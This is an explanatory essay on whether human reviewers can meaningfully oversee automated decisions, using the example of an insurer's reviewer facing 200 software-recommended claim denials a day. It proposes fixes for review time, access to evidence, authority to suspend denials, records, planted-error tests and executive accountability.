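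Deadlines, quotas and a lack of independent information can further reduce a supervisor's control. A doctor might have six minutes per patient, see the software's diagnosis before she asks her first question, and have to write a paragraph if she disagrees. She formally makes the decision because she signs the prescription, but she may have less control than an employee who approves five proposals a day and can telephone the people concerned. Tech Policy Press' *AI efficiency can undermine accountability even with humans in the loop* argues that relying on automation becomes a reasonable way to cope with time pressure and productivity targets. If so, training people to resist automation bias won't help much while the targets stay in place.

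### A reviewer with 200 denials a day

Suppose a health insurer's software pays most claims automatically and recommends denying the rest. A reviewer must confirm or overturn 200 recommended denials in an eight-hour day, and her contract makes her responsible for every decision. If she takes no breaks, she has 2.4 minutes for each one.

#### Time to judge

The insurer should start by finding out how long a proper review takes. Suppose it takes 12 minutes. The 200 files then need 40 hours, which is a full day's work for five reviewers. If the insurer doesn't want to hire four more, it could stop contesting small claims. Paying the 120 smallest would leave 80 files, which two reviewers could read properly in a day.

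If the reviewer read only 40 of her 200 files carefully, the insurer would need to say openly that nobody had reviewed the other 160 claims, and either pay them or hold them until someone had. Confirming those 160 unread wouldn't solve the problem, although reading 40 carefully and confirming the rest might be the most honest use of her day. More training wouldn't solve it either if she still had 200 files.

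#### Information that doesn't come from the software

The reviewer also needs the patient's medical records and the policy itself, because a summary written by the software may leave out whatever the software missed. Three further studies in Skitka's report suggest that this access can help. Students read about situations in which an automated aid and ordinary gauges disagreed, with both equally easy to see. They showed no general preference for the aid, and in one study they followed whichever source was more reliable. Skitka concluded that people usually follow wrong automated advice because they don't look at the other evidence, rather than because they see it and dismiss it. The students made these decisions on paper, with no time pressure, so a busy reviewer might do worse.

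Access to evidence also affects how much blame she deserves. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (2026) suggests that an operator who follows a machine without checking readily accessible evidence against it may be negligent. That seems fair if the medical records are one click away and she has 12 minutes, but much less fair if she has to request them from a hospital and her next file is due in two minutes.

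When the reviewer sees the software's recommendation also matters. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (2024), 150 people in Spain judged whether defendants were guilty, with help from an AI system that was wrong. They judged more accurately when they gave their own opinion before seeing the system's. To copy this, the insurer would have to hide the recommendation and also mix in claims that the software recommended paying, because the reviewer knows that every file she receives now is a recommended denial. Adding 80 of these claims to the 80 denials would double the work to 32 hours, so the insurer might do this on one day in ten and compare her decisions with those she makes on ordinary days.

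#### Authority to stop

The reviewer must be able to overturn a denial without missing a target. Formal authority to do so isn't enough if her employer, like NaviHealth, limits how far patients' stays can depart from its algorithm's projections. She also needs authority over more than individual files. If she notices that the software has rejected nine wheelchair repairs in one morning because it misreads a billing code, overturning those nine doesn't help the patients in her colleagues' queues, so she should be able to suspend all such denials until someone has investigated.

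The supervisor will occasionally be wrong, and the insurer will pay some claims late or unnecessarily. If it disciplines her for that, she will hesitate next time, as the safety driver did after her manager punished her for stopping. The evidence for this remedy comes mostly from cases like NaviHealth rather than from experiments.

#### Records that could help her

A log of who clicked and when does little to help a reviewer defend herself. A fairer record would also show how many files were waiting, which documents she could open, what the software displayed, and any objection she had raised and the reply she got. She should be able to get a copy without suing her employer.

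The insurer should also keep the version of the software and the data it used, so that an independent expert can rerun the claim. If the supplier has replaced them and no copy was kept, the reviewer loses the kind of proof that cleared the Therac-25 operator in Tyler. Apart from such cases and the dispute over Tesla's missing crash data, there seems to be little direct evidence on whether better records change who gets blamed.

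#### Testing the reviewer and the software together

An insurer might find that its software is right on 95 per cent of old claims and assume that the reviewer will catch the remaining errors. It can check this assumption by hiding known mistakes among her files. If it plants 20 wrongful denials in a week's work and she catches five, three-quarters of such errors are probably getting through. The insurer should look for fault in the design of the job before it blames her, particularly if other reviewers do no better. The test also fits Gaube and colleagues' definition of effective oversight, which depends on whether it makes harm less likely and less severe.

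The insurer could use the same test to compare improvements. In *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, Cummings (2006) urged designers to consider how their screens affect accountability. If confirming a denial takes one click and overturning it takes an eight-field form, the insurer could make both take the same effort and see whether reviewers catch more errors. It could also test specific warnings, since Kupfer and colleagues found that information about system errors made people check more.

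The popular idea of adding a second reviewer needs testing before anyone relies on it. Skitka and her colleagues found that two-person crews missed as many events and followed as many wrong recommendations as people working alone. Training people about automation bias reduced the number of wrong recommendations they followed, but not the number of events they missed.

#### An executive who answers for the job

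The insurer should name an executive who can hire more reviewers, redesign the screen and change the quota, because the reviewer can't do any of these. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, attributes automation bias to users, technical design and organisations, and a reviewer has power over only the first. Gaube and colleagues distinguish the person who corrects individual outputs from those who watch for patterns over weeks and those who enforce legal duties. The executive would receive the results of the planted-error tests and the success rate of appeals, and would have to explain in writing why 2.4 minutes, or 12, was enough.

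Some proposals for AI agents include a similar role. Koch and Wellbrock (2026), in *The Integrator Advantage*, recommend a one-page charter for each agent that names its human owner, lists forbidden actions and explains how to shut it down. They haven't tested the charter in companies.

British banking rules go further by making named senior managers personally answerable to regulators for their areas. In 2018 a failed computer migration at TSB locked many customers out of their accounts. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises British banks, fined the bank's former chief information officer £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps to oversee a supplier's part in the project. The case shows that a regulator can penalise someone well above the staff who operate a system, though one fine can't show that naming executives makes systems safer.

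A named executive could still end up in the reviewer's position, held responsible while someone else controls the budget. He needs the power to hire reviewers, delay the software or switch it off. If the board refuses him money for a second reviewer, the record should show that too.
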